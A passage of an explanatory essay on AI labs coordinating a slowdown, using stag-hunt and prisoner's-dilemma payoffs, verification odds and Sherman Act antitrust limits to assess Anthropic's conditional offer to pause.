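In this example, both developers do best when both slow down, and neither has a reason to cheat once it trusts the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A believable offer is valuable because two developers who want to slow down can still end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to slow down.

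Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate an enormous market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q on average, which is more than the 4q from slowing for every q. Even a developer that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a bare promise to slow down is worthless because each side would break it.

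The developers' beliefs about the danger partly determine which of these games they are in. Someone won't value racing alone very highly if they think the first company to build superintelligence in a hurry would probably lose control of it. Warnings like Pachocki's could therefore help, even without committing anyone to anything, if rivals believe them.

More rivals make a slowdown harder to achieve. If a developer has four rivals and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by racing, all four have to slow down. The chance that all four do so reaches two thirds only if each is a little over 90 percent likely to slow down, assuming they decide independently.

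The example also treats the two developers as equals, which fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than the United States and China. For a country that is behind, as 虎嗅网 puts it, slowing down means never catching up, and international coordination and compulsory standards turn the leaders' position into law. If the follower gets only 2.5 when both sides slow down, but still gets 3 from racing alone, it will race whatever it expects the leader to do.

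### What verification changes

Verification helps in two ways, because a developer that catches a rival cheating can start racing again and the cheat no longer gets to race alone. Suppose a developer that slows has some chance of catching a secret racer in time, after which both race and get 2. The table shows how likely the rival must be to slow before slowing becomes the better choice:

| Chance of catching a cheat | If racing alone pays 3 | If racing alone pays 5 |
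|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Never better |
| 25% | 55% | Never better |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing can be the better choice only if the chance of detection is above one third. At 50 percent, the developers need no more trust than in the stag hunt without verification. At 80 percent, the two games are almost the same. The follower in the last example, who gets only 2.5 when both slow, would need a chance of detection above 50 percent.

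These figures leave out false alarms in verification, which would end a real slowdown and take 2 points from each side. They also depend on early detection. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, a monitor who discovers a secret training run after four months is probably too late.

Verification has to be fairly good, though not perfect, and its quality will differ from rival to rival. Evaluators with daily access to an American company would have a decent chance of noticing a large training run that the company had promised not to start, but almost no chance of noticing one in a foreign military data centre. This is a good argument for Amodei's plan to begin with companies in democracies, and it shows why his third step is so much harder. Governments have made a small start on that step. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for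 reporting incidents.

### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement to pause might be illegal even if the leading American companies trusted each other and had good verification, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. A standard example is an agreement to limit production. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

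The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and dealt with the danger. He compares three versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
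- The developers sign an agreement to pause. A court could well treat this as an illegal limit on output.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another company's work, so it operates much like an agreement between them.

Firm commitments, duties for developers to notify each other, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work. Felstead points out that they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. In the payoff example, verification makes an otherwise worthless promise useful, so the most useful kind of offer also carries the most legal risk for a developer that accepts it.

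Companies that agreed to pause might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general as well as customers.

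On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to Felstead, the subscribers would have to show that an agreement existed. That looks difficult, because in their public statements that month, the executives mostly endorsed a slower pace in general terms, without saying who would stop what or for how long. A conditional offer is riskier than an endorsement, because if one company says "we'll slow down if you do" and a rival says yes, the exchange starts to look like an offer and an acceptance.

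Amodei had already acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both may be right, because they seem to be talking about different kinds of safety work. OpenAI can delay its own model, improve its monitoring or let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but it probably needs legal protection before it agrees with Anthropic and Google on how fast all three may go.

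Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could issue guidance on when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause before condemning it. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposal for federal legislation would have this advantage, at least for whatever the law required. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, because the AI industry is already concentrated and companies could use one as cover for ordinary collusion.

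### Does a conditional offer cost anything?

Critics were suspicious of Anthropic's June offer from the start. Fortune (2026) noted that the offer came a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares, and soon after it became the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Some observers wondered whether talk of dangerously powerful AI was meant to create excitement before the sale.

The more serious objection is that an offer costs nothing if nobody expects rivals to meet its conditions. If a pause would cost Anthropic a tenth of that valuation, and the chance that enough rivals ever join is 1 percent, the expected cost of the offer is about $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. Any benefit to its reputation, however, arrives at once. If the chance were 30 percent, the expected cost would be about $29 billion, and a company that still made the offer would deserve much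 more credit. Amodei considers a global pause extremely unlikely, so Anthropic's leaders probably put the chance closer to 1 percent.

Anthropic's actions in the meantime also count against the offer. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls to slow down. The Straits Times linked the speed-up to help from AI, which is what Anthropic had warned about in June and what Amodei had wanted to slow in September.

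The finding shows that Anthropic's warnings in June hadn't kept it from speeding up in the way it was warning about, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. It compares 2026 with 2025, so much of the acceleration may have happened before his September essay, and Anthropic's waiting period and the delay to its next model came after the finding. METR published the finding within weeks of Anthropic agreeing to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which suggests that Anthropic was willing to let outsiders publish awkward things about it.

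Anthropic replies that stopping alone would do little good. It wrote in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't create the wider discussion that the world lacks. Felstead agrees, and cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, which tens of thousands of people signed and no lab followed. A lone pause corresponds to the 0 in the payoff example, which a developer gets for slowing while its rival races. In February, for much the same reason, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally.

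This reply is a strong argument against a long halt but a much weaker one against a modest slowdown. A developer with a two-month lead can give up one month and still be ahead. Losing the lead may also matter less than Anthropic suggests. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. He admits in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

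A conditional offer can still be useful if rivals believe it. In the stag hunt, two developers will both race if each thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of slowing, but both would slow if an offer raised that estimate to 70 percent. A rival that watches Anthropic speed up has less reason to believe its offer. Postponing a model or giving evaluators a desk would make the offer more believable, so these small unilateral steps are worth more than the time they gain directly.

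Anthropic could make the offer more believable, and more costly, by being specific. It could promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt the same rule and let evaluators confirm it. Everyone could see whether the condition had been met, and the two rivals would know what they had to do. Under current antitrust law, though, Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise against publishing that promise, because a named rival could accept it.
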